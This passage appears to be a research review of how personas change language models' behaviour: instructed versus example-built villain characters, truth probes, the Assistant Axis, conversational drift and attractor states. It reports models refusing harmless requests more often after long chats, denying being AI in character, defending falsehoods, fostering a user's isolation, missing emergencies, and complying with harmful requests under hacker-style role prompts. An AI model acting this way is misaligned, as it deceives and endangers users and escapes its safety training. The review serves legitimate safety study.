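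This changes how to read the four-way comparison, because the examples contain no order to stay in character and so are closer to the bare name than to the full prompt. The examples produce 0.55 less value drift than the full prompt but only 0.09 less than the bare name, so most of the instructed Voldemort's harmful behaviour seems to come from being told to stay in character. The difference in depth holds up better, at 0.85 against 0.48. Adding the same order to the examples would be another test of its effect, but *Personascope* has no such condition.

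The persona selection model suggested that a villain persona the model wasn't asked to adopt should persist more than an instructed one when the questions change topic. In these tests, the instructed villain persisted more. But its instruction was still in the context and applied to every question, so the tests can't distinguish a stable character from a model following its instruction. A fairer test would remove the instruction after some turns and leave the model's replies in place.

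The nine-turn test comes closest to a live conversation. In one published transcript, the system-prompted Voldemort refuses a request about dangerous chemicals at the third turn and gives advice on suppressing the press at the ninth. Berczi and colleagues present this as erosion over the conversation, but the two requests are different, and the same version also gave similar advice in reply to a single question. The transcript therefore doesn't show that the turns in between made any difference.

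### Other models and other characters

Berczi and colleagues repeated the instruction and example conditions on Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 4.5, with Voldemort, Stalin, Darth Vader and Marie Curie as the characters. Llama behaved much like GPT-4.1. With Voldemort's system prompt, Llama reached a depth of 0.96, while Claude reached only 0.35, less than GPT-4.1 reached with examples alone. The model used can therefore matter more than whether the persona is set by instruction or by examples.

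Claude seldom refused the identity questions, but it more often answered as the assistant, and identified as Voldemort at a rate of 0.43 compared with 0.95 for GPT-4.1. Examples barely changed Claude's answers. Berczi and colleagues think Anthropic's character and safety training is the likely cause. That is plausible, but three models from three companies differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. All three are also older than the leading models of December 2026.

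Curie was the harmless control. Models adopted her deeply and showed no value drift, so deep adoption alone doesn't make a model more willing to cause harm. The score measures little besides harm, so her values may have changed the answers in other ways.

Berczi and colleagues found the same with Spiral, a persona they took from *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an account of ChatGPT users who believed that a persona had awakened in their chatbot. They induced it in GPT-4o with a short seed prompt. Adoption depth reached 0.81, yet the model refused all 40 harmful requests and scored 96 and 94 out of 100 on the two sets of value questions. A longer briefing raised the depth to 0.93, and the behaviour stayed just as benign.

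People often describe personas like Spiral as developing over a conversation, which would make Spiral a natural test of the gradual route, but a seed prompt is much closer to an instruction. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* found, in the few transcripts available, that users often started with a seed prompt, so even the original cases may have been less gradual than they looked.

Most *Personascope* configurations used eight samples per question, while the Voldemort comparison used 32. If a model gives the target answer half the time, the standard error on that question is about 18 percentage points with eight samples and about 9 with 32. Berczi and colleagues report that scores changed little when they increased the number of samples from eight to 32. Their confidence intervals do not account for differences between training runs or prompt wordings.

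Question wording had a larger effect. Voldemort justified its knowledge in character at a rate of 0.94 when a leading question invited it to, and 0.55 when the question was open. In the tagged model, the score on one probe of how the persona sees the assistant fell from 0.80 to zero. The headline scores all use the open wording. Small differences between routes in this kind of test should therefore carry little weight unless the wording is identical.

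### Did examples make the model worse or not?

The small drift in values under examples seems to contradict an earlier result from largely the same team. In February 2026, *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* reported that harmless facts about Hitler sharply lowered a model's alignment score. Several differences between the two studies together explain much of the conflict.

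The largest falls in February were in Llama, while GPT-4.1, the model behind the four Voldemorts, was already fairly resistant.

The questions also differ. Only two of the six parts of value drift resemble the open questions used in February, and most of the rest depend on whether the model refuses harmful requests. If value drift is a plain average of its six parts, and examples lower the scores on both sets of value questions by 25 points and change nothing else, value drift would be 2 × 0.25 / 6, or about 0.08, close to the 0.09 that Berczi and colleagues measured. But averaging can't be the whole explanation, because in the *Personascope* charts the Voldemort and Stalin built from examples are near zero on every part of value drift, including the value questions.

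The results also depend on which questions are chosen, even among similar ones. On the full set of questions that earlier researchers had written to detect misalignment, Llama's February score fell by only about 23 points, much less than on the five main questions.

The characters also differ. Hitler's politics are the best-known thing about him, and a question about ruling the world directly invites them. *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* also tested the Terminator, who is a killer in the first film and a protector in the second. When given facts that pointed to the killer, GPT-4.1 gave evil responses about 44% of the time after a single example and 70–79% after more. Llama reached only about 30% after 32 examples. GPT-4.1 had resisted the Hitler persona better than Llama but was more susceptible to this one, so its low score for Voldemort is weak evidence of how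 it would respond to other characters.

Finally, the two scores measure different things. The February score depended on what the character said, so a speech about crushing one's enemies would lower it even if the model would refuse to help anyone do it. Most of the value drift score depends on whether the model helps. The most likely explanation is that examples change what a character says more easily than what the model will help with. Running both sets of questions on the same model and character would test this directly.

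### What the model represents as true

Sturgeon and colleagues used their truth probe to test whether a persona also changes what the model treats as fact. To build the probe, they recorded the model's internal activity while it read 800 true and 800 false statements, and fitted a direction that separates the two groups. A new statement's score is its position along this direction. A high score suggests that the model represents the statement as true, although the probe may partly track how plausible or familiar the statement sounds.

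For each of fifteen historical personas, the researchers wrote 120 statements that are false today but that the person would have believed, such as Darwin's belief that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. They wrote another 120 on similar topics that are false today and that the person would also have rejected, such as the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth. Taking on a persona lowered the probe scores of nearly all statements, true ones included, so the change for a single group means little. The useful figure is the difference between the two groups, called the protection gap:

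protection gap = (change for falsehoods the persona believed) − (change for falsehoods the persona rejected)

A positive gap means that the persona's own mistakes lost less than other falsehoods did.

The challenge test measures the same thing in behaviour. The researchers put a false claim in the model's reply, as if the model had just made it in character, and the user then objected, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Another model judged whether the next reply defended the claim, withdrew it or hedged.

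The results below are for Llama 3.3 70B. Identity adoption is the share of answers that matched the persona, and the worldview rating measures how fully the model's answers to open questions were in character.

| Route | Identity adoption | Worldview rating (0–100) | Protection gap | Defended the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 100% | 59 | +0.86 | Less often than after fine-tuning |
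| 32 examples | 50% | 30 | +0.46 | Less often than after fine-tuning |
| Fine-tuning on 300 answers | 98% | 87 | +0.93 | 14% |
| Character training | not given | not given | +0.56 | 62% |

An instruction, a set of examples and ordinary fine-tuning all produced a model that talks like Darwin and backs down when challenged, usually without leaving the role. In an example from Sturgeon and colleagues' summary of the work, the fine-tuned Darwin asserts that the aether carries light, then answers an objection with "I confess I am no physicist". When challenged on beliefs of their era that are still true today, fine-tuned personas defended them 65% of the time, so they didn't give in to every objection.

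### More examples, and a gap that depends on the layer

Nearly half of the rise in the worldview rating came between ten and fifteen examples. The rating was 5 with no examples, 3 with four, 13 with ten and 26 with fifteen. Roughly doubling the number of examples to 32 raised it only to 30.

That is half the rating under a system prompt, but the examples may have failed to identify some characters rather than produced a weaker version of each one. They worked for famous people and failed for obscure ones. If the half that worked were as fully in character as an instructed persona, and the rest stayed at the starting level, the average would be 0.50 × 59 + 0.50 × 5, or 32, which is close to the measured 30. *Personascope* does find a weaker Voldemort under examples, but its questions put the persona under pressure, while the questions here were open.

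The protection gap for examples is +0.46 in the main results, measured at layer 56, and +0.88 in several of the paper's appendix tables, measured at layer 30. A language model processes text through a series of layers, 80 in this version of Llama, and a probe can read any of them.

Layer 56 is a better choice than layer 30 for using the probe on text in chat format. Sturgeon and colleagues trained the probe on plain text and then tested it on text in chat format. At layer 56, it ranked a true statement above a false one 92% of the time, but at layers 24 to 30 it did no better than chance. An appendix defends layer 30 on the grounds that the probe scored well there on plain text, but that doesn't justify using it for experiments in chat format.

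The appendix also shows that much of the gap at layer 30 does not depend on the particular person. Neutral encyclopedia facts gave a gap of +0.33, and facts from the other fourteen personas gave +0.67, about three quarters of the full effect. The gap was no larger with 32 facts than with ten, although identity adoption had doubled. With 32 facts, the largest gap was for the nameless 1930s radio engineer. A context full of old biographies seems enough to favour old beliefs, at least on Llama. In the smaller Qwen 3 8B, only facts about the right person produced a positive gap.

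These gaps are in the probe's own units, so +0.86 doesn't mean that the model came most of the way to accepting the aether. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, fine-tuning raised the persona's mistaken beliefs by only 0.05. When the researchers trained a new probe on each fine-tuned model and used this scale, the protection gap for fine-tuning at layer 56 disappeared. The comparison between instruction and examples is no firmer, since instruction had nearly twice the gap on Llama but the two were equal on Qwen, at 0.03 on the calibrated scale. The challenge test is better evidence, and it found that the model had little commitment to what it had said, whether it had been instructed or shown examples.

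### Training that goes deeper

Character training, a method from *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025), changed this result. A researcher describes the character in about ten first-person statements. A teacher model plays the character, and the model in training learns to prefer the teacher's replies to its own. The model in training then writes reflections on its new character, holds conversations with itself, and trains on both.

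Llama models that Sturgeon and colleagues trained this way defended their persona's false beliefs 62% of the time. They also denied modern facts unknown in the persona's era 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. None of the lighter methods, such as instructions or examples, produced a comparable shift in the probe scores of these facts.

*Personascope* and *Open Character Training* can both be right, although a reader objected that their findings conflict. In *Personascope*, Berczi and colleagues concluded that a short system prompt can go as deep as fine-tuning on models that take on personas readily. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya and colleagues found trained characters more robust than system prompts against attempts to break the role. But Berczi and colleagues used narrow fine-tuning on a large model, whereas Maiya and colleagues used a much richer procedure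 on models of four to eight billion parameters. The kind of training made the difference between 14% and 62% in the challenge test, where the model and the characters stayed the same.

For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues included emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples, in this case harmful medical advice. Their misaligned Llama gave misaligned answers to only 6% of open questions, but defended false claims 56% of the time. The probe's scores for false claims about historical atrocities moved 0.28 of the way from false to true on its calibrated scale. In one exchange, the model said that Pol Pot's evacuation of cities had no harmful consequences, and repeated the claim when challenged.

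The amount of training doesn't explain the difference. With the same number of training samples, models trained on answers in the voice of Ada Lovelace defended her false beliefs at most 10% of the time, while misaligned models defended theirs 33–49% of the time. But this doesn't compare two ways of producing the same character, because the misaligned models have no named persona and were tested on different statements. They also defended false claims about neutral subjects, so part of the effect may be a general tendency to defend anything false they have just said.

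### Three meanings of honesty

The claim that a persona makes a model less honest can mean that the model asserts falsehoods in character, stands by them when challenged, or won't admit to being an AI. The two June studies suggest that these behaviors don't always occur together.

A model that plays Darwin convincingly will assert things now known to be false, whether the persona came from an instruction or from examples. This doesn't mislead a user who asked for Darwin, but it might mislead someone who doesn't know the model is playing a role. With both methods, Llama usually withdrew the claim after a single objection, so users can easily check an answer by objecting, but only if they doubt it in the first place.

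The routes differ most clearly in whether the model admits to being an AI. A model told to play Voldemort in a system prompt could stay in character even when the user asked for the underlying model, whereas a model given examples of the character usually dropped the role. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) proposes rules for when a model should do so. A model playing a starship captain can answer "Are you the captain?" in character, but it should leave the role when the user sincerely wants to know whether it is an AI. By that standard, the instructed Voldemort does worse than the one built from examples.

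Instructions can have this effect even when the persona isn't a villain. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) tested models with questions about the source of their expertise. With no persona, or with an explicit assistant identity, the models disclosed that they were AI in 99.8–99.9% of responses. With a professional persona, they did so in 36.2%. The rate also varied by profession, and some models disclosed 55 to 69 percentage points more often as a financial adviser than as a neurosurgeon. These questions are less direct than "Are you an AI?", so the low rate partly reflects omission, which happens more easily than outright denial. The study did not test professional personas that emerged from examples or conversation.

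### Prepared examples and real conversations

A block of supplied examples differs from a real conversation because no user reacts to the answers and the whole block arrives at once. The model may also be able to tell that someone else wrote the answers. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that post-trained models recognise and react to text they generated themselves, and *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether eight models can detect text inserted into their earlier replies. The same problem affects the challenge test. The researchers had written the false claim into the reply, so some of the retractions may be evidence only that the model would never have made the claim itself.

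A model's own replies influence what it does later. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replayed recorded user messages after replacing the model's earlier replies with neutral text. Later performance changed, even when the neutral text was as long as the original. The effect was +0.223 in one kind of task and −0.133 in coding, so its direction depends on the task.

No published study appears to have built the same harmful character both by instruction and over real turns and then compared safety and honesty, though a few come close. *Emergi-PersonaOS* (2026) compared an agent that had a fixed written persona with one that had only the dialogue. The agent with the written persona had an average behaviour rating of 4.45, and the other had 2.77. However, the ratings measure fidelity to the character, which an agent has little chance of matching without a description. *The Persona Is Still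 There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines agents that lose the system-level instruction for a persona while the conversation about it remains in the context.

The best evidence on whether building up a persona gradually matters in itself comes from *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025), a study of how models describe themselves. Researchers interviewed models either as if they were therapy clients or in a non-clinical interview about their lives, and counted recurring themes in the answers. In half of the 200 sessions, each answer stayed in the context for the next question, while in the other half, the researchers asked every question in a fresh context.

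The sessions without history still produced 96.4% as many themes overall as those with it. On a response that followed a shift in the interview, the figure was 75.2%, and ChatGPT and Grok expressed more of the themes when they had the history. Most of the pattern therefore came from the questions and their framing, and the earlier conversation strengthened it at certain points. The study had no matching instructed persona and did not test harmful requests, so it shows only how much a conversation adds when the questions stay the same.

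## How conversation moves a model away from its default character

In the experiments with Voldemort and Darwin, researchers chose the character in advance and wrote the text that produced it. Most people who use a chatbot start with the default assistant, but after enough turns it may behave like someone else without anyone having planned it. To study this, Lu and colleagues built the Assistant Axis, which measures how far a model is from its default at any point in a conversation.

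### Building the axis

Lu and colleagues used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With another model's help, they wrote a list of 275 roles, such as consultant, gamer, oracle and ghost, and five system prompts for each role. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, for a total of 1,200 replies per role. One question asks how the model views people who take credit for others' work, which a diplomat and a cynic would answer differently.

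A judge model removed the replies that didn't express the role. For each role, the researchers averaged the activity at the model's middle layer over all the tokens of the remaining replies, which gave them a vector of several thousand numbers. They obtained a vector for the default assistant from its replies to the same questions, with either no system prompt or one that told the model to behave normally.

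The axis is the default assistant's average minus the average of the roles:

v = a(default) − (1/R) · Σ a(role)

Here R is the number of roles that the model took on fully, without mentioning that it was an AI. The position of a new reply, with average activity h, is its projection onto the axis:

position = h · v / ‖v‖

Suppose the activity consisted of only two numbers, with the default assistant at (4, 1) and the average role at (1, 1). The axis is then (3, 0), which puts the default at position 4 and the average role at 1. A reply at (2, 5) has position 2, a third of the way from the average role to the default. Its second number is far from both averages but doesn't affect its position, because the projection measures only what separates the assistant from the roles.

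Subtracting one average from another always gives a direction, even if it means nothing. Lu and colleagues therefore looked for the main direction along which the roles differ, leaving out the default assistant. In all three models, this direction ran from bards, ghosts and tricksters to reviewers, analysts and consultants. The default assistant lay almost at the consultants' end, but nearer the middle on the next nine directions. So the largest difference between characters in these models is roughly how much they resemble the assistant.

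Steering showed that the axis also affects behaviour. When the researchers told Qwen that it was a debugger and asked for its name, it said it was Qwen, a language model. When they steered its activity away from the assistant end of the axis, it said it was Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write in mystical, theatrical prose.

Much of the axis seems to exist before post-training creates the assistant. Pushing two base models toward the assistant end made them describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants, and less often as having a religious purpose. Post-training apparently built the assistant character from helpful human types that the model had already learned.

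The axis is one of several possible measures. *Many Are My Names* (2026) constructs a similar direction and uses it only as a measuring scale, without claiming that it is the only direction for the assistant. The model's default state also varies by language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that this state is more like the English one in languages that make up more of the web (ρ = 0.865). A reading that counts as normal in English could therefore be misleading in a language with little training text.

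### Which conversations cause drift

To measure drift, Lu and colleagues had other models play the user in conversations about coding, writing, therapy-like topics and the philosophy of AI. They wrote five user personas for each domain and generated 20 topics per persona, giving 100 conversations per domain of up to 15 turns each. They repeated the experiment with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as the user so that the results wouldn't depend on one model. The model under test had no system prompt, so the experiment did not measure the fading of an instructed persona.

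Coding conversations stayed close to the default throughout. Writing conversations mostly did too, although Gemma drifted somewhat, probably because users asked it for particular creative voices. Therapy-like and philosophical conversations moved all three models well away from the assistant end, whichever model played the user. In Llama, talk about whether an AI has experiences had the largest effect.

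The researchers also grouped individual user messages by meaning and compared the replies that followed. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model near its default character. The model moved away from that character after messages that disclosed emotional distress, asked for a specific authorial voice, or pressed it to describe its own experience. One user complained that the model was "still hedging", a complaint that a cautious default assistant is likely to provoke.

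Some of this movement may be a change in tone rather than character. The traits at the far end of the axis include "dramatic" and "enigmatic", so a warm reply to a distressed person could score lower than a debugging tip even if the same assistant wrote both. Low scores also don't always reflect movement, since many therapy-like and philosophical conversations started low on a closely related measure and stayed there.

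Another weakness is that the simulated users were told the purpose was "evoking interesting persona behavior", which real users seldom have in mind. The instructions were the same in all four domains, so they don't explain why drift differs between therapy and coding, but they may have made drift more common than it is in ordinary use.

### Whether drift has momentum

Suppose a user's messages become steadily more intimate and the model's position falls with them. Two different processes could produce this. In one, each message pushes the model some distance from wherever it already was, and the pushes add up:

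position(t) = position(t−1) + g(message t)

In the other, each message calls for a certain position, and the model goes there regardless of what came before:

position(t) = f(message t)

Only the process in which pushes accumulate has momentum. To find out which process fits better, Lu and colleagues converted about 15,000 user messages per model into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They used the embeddings to predict the position of the model's next reply and how far that reply had moved from the previous one. They report the results as R², the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for.

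The latest message predicted the model's position well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77) but hardly predicted the change in position (R² of 0.10). If the effects of successive messages accumulated, the latest message should have predicted the change, so the results favour the process without momentum.

On that reading, a conversation can drift gradually even though nothing accumulates inside the model. The user's messages change a little at a time, and the character of each reply depends mostly on the latest message. A long conversation would then be no more dangerous than a short one that ended with the same kind of message, and a plain request for a checklist should return the model to its default character.

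The regression doesn't fully separate the effect of the user's latest message from the effect of the earlier conversation, because the message depends partly on that conversation. For example, a user might write something intimate at turn twelve partly because the model replied warmly at turn eleven. The model's earlier drift can therefore influence its later position through the user, and the regression would count all of that influence as an effect of the latest message.

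The high R² for position may also simply reflect differences between domains. The messages came from all four domains, whose typical positions differ. Messages about grief and messages about Python have easily distinguishable embeddings, so the regression could predict position fairly well from the subject alone. Running it within a single domain would show how much the particular message adds to the prediction.

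The low R² for change is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose there is no momentum, and the latest message accounts for 65% of the variation in position. The change in position depends just as much on the previous message, which the regression omits. If successive messages were unrelated, the R² for change would be about 0.33. If the positions that successive messages call for correlate at about 0.56, as they might in a conversation that stays on one subject, it falls to 0.10. The low R² is therefore expected without momentum, but it could also come from a mixed process, in which the model moves only part of the way toward the position each message calls for.

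### The same question after different histories

A more direct test is to ask a fixed question after different conversations. *ContextEcho* does this with recordings of real work by coding agents, models that read files and run commands over hours or days. It copies a session at some point, asks the copy a question, and then discards the copy so that the question can't affect later measurements. For comparison, it asks the same question after meaningless filler with the same length and turn structure.

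The main questions asked the model about itself, such as its favourite programming language. A judge model scored each answer from 3, for the typical assistant reply that it has no preferences, down to 0, for an unhedged personal choice. After one long session, the scores of 17 of 23 models differed by at least 0.30 points from their own scores after filler text, and were nearly always lower. Since the question was the same in both conditions, the earlier text must have affected the answers.

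The effect didn't build up over the session, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 0.68 points lower at the first step, Haiku 4.5 reached a similar gap by the fifth step, and Sonnet 4.6 by the twenty-fifth. The gap didn't clearly grow after that in any of the three, up to step 1,500, and Opus 4.1 never shifted noticeably. Across 57 sessions, the gap was slightly larger in the first third than in the last. Sessions with shuffled contents and sessions from unrelated projects had about the same effect as the real history.

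The effect levels off early, as it does with prepared examples. A small amount of real work seems enough to suggest a colleague with opinions rather than a cautious chatbot, and a thousand more steps of the same kind don't increase the effect.

*ContextEcho* and Lu and colleagues appear to disagree about coding because they measured different things. Lu and colleagues found that coding hardly moved models along the Assistant Axis, but they measured the model while it was helping with code. *ContextEcho* interrupted the work with a personal question. Naming a favourite language is also a mild departure from the default, and models still scored nearly perfectly on questions about their identity.

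The two measures can even move in opposite directions. In the benchmark study, researchers steered Qwen 3 32B back toward the assistant end of the axis after a coding session. The projection recovered as planned, but the scores for the model's answers fell slightly. The steering may have been too weak, because the researchers steered at only one layer, and Lu and colleagues found that a related intervention worked only across several layers at once. The axis may also not capture this kind of drift.

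Newer models vary widely. In tests added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points, the most of any model in the extended study, while Claude Fable 5.1 shifted by 0.16 and GPT-6 by 0.01. The ranking of models is more reliable than the size of the effect. For one model, the average shift across the 57 sessions was 0.17 points when scored by the main judge and −0.12 when scored by another. Most models were also reading a session that Claude had produced, so their results show how they respond to a transcript they didn't write rather than how far they would drift in their own conversations.

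In spoken conversations with older people, the assistant strayed from its job more often as the session went on. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) counted 455 such turns out of 4,338. In physical-wellness sessions, they rose from 3% of the assistant's turns in the first tenth to 38% about two-thirds of the way through. This is drift from an assigned role rather than from the model's default character. The activities may also change during a care session, so the rise could reflect harder material in the middle instead of a cumulative effect of the conversation.

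### Distance from the default and harm

Drift matters for safety only if a model far from its default is more likely to do harm. Lu and colleagues tested this with two-turn conversations. In the first turn, the model took on one of the 275 roles and answered one of ten harmless questions, giving 2,750 openings. In the second, it received one of 440 questions that invited a harmful answer. The researchers compared the model's position after the first turn with the share of harmful answers in the second.

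The further a model was from the default, the more often it gave harmful answers, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52 in the three models. Squared, these correlations mean that position accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation between openings. Models at the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers, while those at the far end varied widely in how often they did.

The angel and demon roles are both very unlike the assistant and lie at a similar distance from it, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. The axis measures how unlike the assistant a character is, but it doesn't capture how these two roles' values differ. A low position is therefore a sign that the model has left a character that developers trained to be safe. Developers can't tell from position alone whether the new character is kind or cruel, so an alarm based only on position would go off for both.

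All the roles in this experiment came from instructions, so the correlation is good evidence about instructed personas but only suggestive about those that develop gradually in conversation. A model prompted to play a demon and a model that has become a confidant over thirty turns of conversation about grief may have the same position, but nobody has shown that they are equally likely to help with a crime.

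Instructed personas designed to cause harm had a much larger effect. Lu and colleagues took 1,100 pairs of prompts and questions from an existing collection. Each prompt tells the model to be someone likely to comply, such as a hacker or a conspiracy theorist. The models gave harmful answers to between 65.3% and 88.5% of the questions with the role, and to between 0.5% and 4.5% without it.

The role weakens a model's refusals somewhat less than the contrast suggests, because some of the questions are harmful only in combination with the role. For example, one asks for good ways to reduce overhead costs. This is ordinarily a harmless question about running a company, but a model playing a business owner known for tax evasion could answer it with advice on hiding money.

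Steering gives some evidence that a model's distance from the assistant end itself affects how often it gives harmful answers. Steering the models toward that end made harmful answers much less common, and the models usually redirected the user to something harmless rather than refusing. Steering them away from it made harmful answers only slightly more common, perhaps because the role had already moved them most of the way in that direction.

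Lu and colleagues give no comparable rates for conversations that drifted by themselves. For these they offer case studies.

### Four conversations

In one case, the first message told Qwen to be a broker who deals in inside information. Its position dropped immediately, and it gave unethical advice. The user then alternated between questions about the broker's past, which lowered the position further, and general requests for explanations, which raised it. After enough explanations, the position returned to its usual range. Qwen then refused to help with a forged document in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently complied with earlier harmful requests.

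Here an instructed persona faded under ordinary questions, which supports the idea that the latest messages largely determine the model's position. But the return took several explanations, and the model still complied half the time once it was back in range, so some influence of the earlier conversation seems to have remained.

The other three cases had no such instruction. In one, a user confided in Qwen about a painful experience and gradually withdrew from other people. Qwen offered itself as a permanent companion, supported the withdrawal and missed a possible sign of danger. In another, Llama began by describing itself as a tool for answering questions, later told the user that their relationship was special, and finally encouraged the user when it should have recognised an emergency. In the last, Qwen affirmed a user's delusions about a new kind of AI mind.

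In all three, the position fell as the replies got worse. The researchers then replayed the same user messages with activation capping, which keeps the model's activity within its normal range, and the harmful replies disappeared. This is better evidence than the falling position alone, because the user's words were the same both times.

The cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often. The researchers sought out conversations likely to go wrong, in which a person or another model played a vulnerable user. Gemma, Qwen and Llama were also already much less capable than the strongest models when the study appeared in January 2026, and none of them used extended reasoning.

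### When two models talk to each other

If users' messages largely determine how a model's character changes, a conversation without a human should show how it changes on its own. Researchers run such conversations by having two copies of a model talk to each other, with each copy receiving the other's replies as if a user had written them. The copies often settle into a recognisable pattern however the conversation starts. The researchers call this an attractor state, a term for a state that a physical system tends toward from many starting points.

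The best-known example comes from Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) recounts that over 90% of conversations between two copies of the model moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols and near-silence. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. In *Claude Finds God*, a magazine interview with Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish, the interviewer compared it to Buddhism or Eastern mysticism.

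Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* explains the pattern as a small bias that grows through repetition. A slight tendency to bring up consciousness is almost invisible in one reply, but when two copies of the model talk, each builds on the other's reply by adding a little more. An ideal learner's own replies wouldn't push it steadily in one direction, so an attractor suggests a consistent bias in the model.

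Ko and Geiping looked for attractors in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They embedded each reply and subtracted the average for its topic, which left mainly differences in style and approach. When copies of one model debated each other, the replies from all the models started in a similar region, then each model's replies moved toward a region of their own. The same happened when neither copy had a side to defend, and repeated runs ended in similar places.

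They also offer a separation score, which is the average squared distance from a model's endpoints to those of the nearest other model, divided by the spread of the model's own endpoints. They take the scores, which range from 1.50 to 4.08, as evidence of separate regions because all exceed one. But the score can't fall below one, because the average squared distance between two groups includes the spread of both. Two completely overlapping groups of equal spread would score 2, and several models scored less than that. The diverging paths and the repeated runs are better evidence of separate regions.

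When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 24% closer together than the endpoints the same models reached when each talked to itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved 27% of the way toward its partner's usual endpoint, compared with 67% for GPT-4.1 nano. Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do so too. A model's drift therefore depends partly on its partner's character, as it does with human users.

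By contrast, the models' opinions didn't grow more extreme without assigned sides. Each model settled at its own level of support for the proposition. With assigned sides, some models moved toward neutrality, one began to favour the position it was supposed to oppose, and Grok kept to its assigned side. If a small bias does grow through repetition, it seems to affect how these models talk more than what they advocate.

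The forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes 30-turn conversations started with five different invitations to talk about anything. Two copies of GPT-5.2 designed frameworks and procedures and kept refining them, while Grok's conversations ended in word salad. Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck less often, and sometimes remarked that the conversation had become a loop. Grok's conversations still broke down when one copy was asked to play a human user. A chat about spreadsheets turned into capital letters and emoji about football and video games.

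One of the post's experiments tested an instruction against gradual drift, using a system prompt that forbade copies of GPT-5.2 to design systems, frameworks or decision trees. The conversation began normally, but by the twenty-second turn the copies had built a branching procedure for choosing a ten-minute task. When the researcher also gave them a topic, climbing, they kept to it in all three runs, though in minute technical detail. So the prohibition only delayed the pattern, and adding a topic worked better. The experiment covered only a handful of conversations with one model, but it fits the finding that bounded tasks keep a model near its default.

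Tests on OLMo give little support to the post's conjecture that attractors appear because an unusual conversation makes the model revert to behaving like a base model. OLMo's developers publish versions from different stages of training, which can be compared. After 6,000 steps of fine-tuning on sample conversations, every run ended with the copies repeating the same polite offers of help, which are typical of an assistant rather than of raw web text. Versions from late in reinforcement learning mostly drifted into meditative fragments instead. The stage of post-training therefore seems to affect how the conversation ends.

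Reaching such a state doesn't necessarily make a model more dangerous. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran open-ended conversations of 60 messages between copies of seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached spiritual bliss within the first half. The researchers then placed each finished conversation before a set of dangerous scientific requests. Every model that had often answered such requests unsafely gave safe answers more often after the conversation, although the gain was marginal for GPT-4.1 nano.

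The mystical tone resembles what Lu and colleagues produced by steering models far from the assistant, so these models may have become safer while moving away from their default. This is a guess, because Lopez-Sola and colleagues tracked the conversations' wording, not the models' position on the Assistant Axis. Safety improved more after conversations that reached bliss, but those conversations came mostly from different models than the conversations that didn't, so bliss may not be the cause. DeepSeek also gave fewer harmful answers after a conversation about arithmetic. A long run of harmless replies may simply be evidence that the speaker is harmless, just as a long run of misconduct is evidence of the opposite. Part of the gain may also be caution, since Grok 4.3 refused about six times as many harmless requests after these conversations as before.

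## How an instructed character fades

An instructed character starts out strong because the context for the model's first reply holds little besides the instruction and one user message. The character usually weakens as the conversation goes on. Researchers first suggested that the model attends less to the instruction as other text accumulates. Later experiments support part of that explanation, but they also show that what the user talks about and how developers trained the model affect how fast the character fades.

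### The two-chatbot experiment

In a 2024 experiment, Li and colleagues had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other, using system prompts from a set of 100 that they had written. The prompts covered languages, answer formats, facts to remember, multiple-choice answers and characters. Only the character prompts set a persona, so the experiment measures how long many kinds of instructions last.

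To measure how well the model followed its prompt at a given round, the researchers replaced the partner's message from that round of the recorded conversation with a fixed test question and had the model answer again. A model told always to reply in French might be asked what to do in London as a tourist. A short program then scored the answer from 0 to 1. For the French prompt, the score was a language detector's confidence that the answer was in French. The test question never became part of the conversation, so it couldn't affect later rounds.

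The average score across 200 conversations fell markedly within eight rounds. GPT-3.5's score also declined. Some of the questions were meant to tempt the model out of character, such as asking a relentlessly joyful character about its most disappointing experience. Such questions would lower scores overall, but they don't explain the decline, because the model faced the same question at every round. Leins and colleagues cite later work by Robinette and colleagues that found a similar decline in several model architectures as conversations grew longer.

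### Attention decay

To choose the next token, a language model combines information from all the earlier ones. Components called attention heads set how much each earlier token counts. A head gives token j a score sⱼ, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token j = e^(sⱼ) / Σₖ e^(sₖ)

Attention decay is a fall in the share of this weight that goes to the system prompt. If all the scores are equal, a prompt of P tokens in a context of N tokens gets a share of P/N. A 200-token instruction then gets 10% of the attention in a 2,000-token context and 0.25% in an 80,000-token one. The instruction is still there word for word, but with a fortieth of its earlier share. (In a session that resumes without its persona prompt, the case that *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* examines, the share is zero.)

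Real attention heads don't weight all tokens equally, and they may give more weight to those in the system prompt. The last column below shows the case where each token in the system prompt gets 20 times the weight of a token outside it.

| Context length (tokens) | Share of a 200-token prompt, even attention | Share if each prompt token counts 20 times |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10% | 69% |
| 8,000 | 2.5% | 34% |
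| 80,000 | 0.25% | 4.8% |

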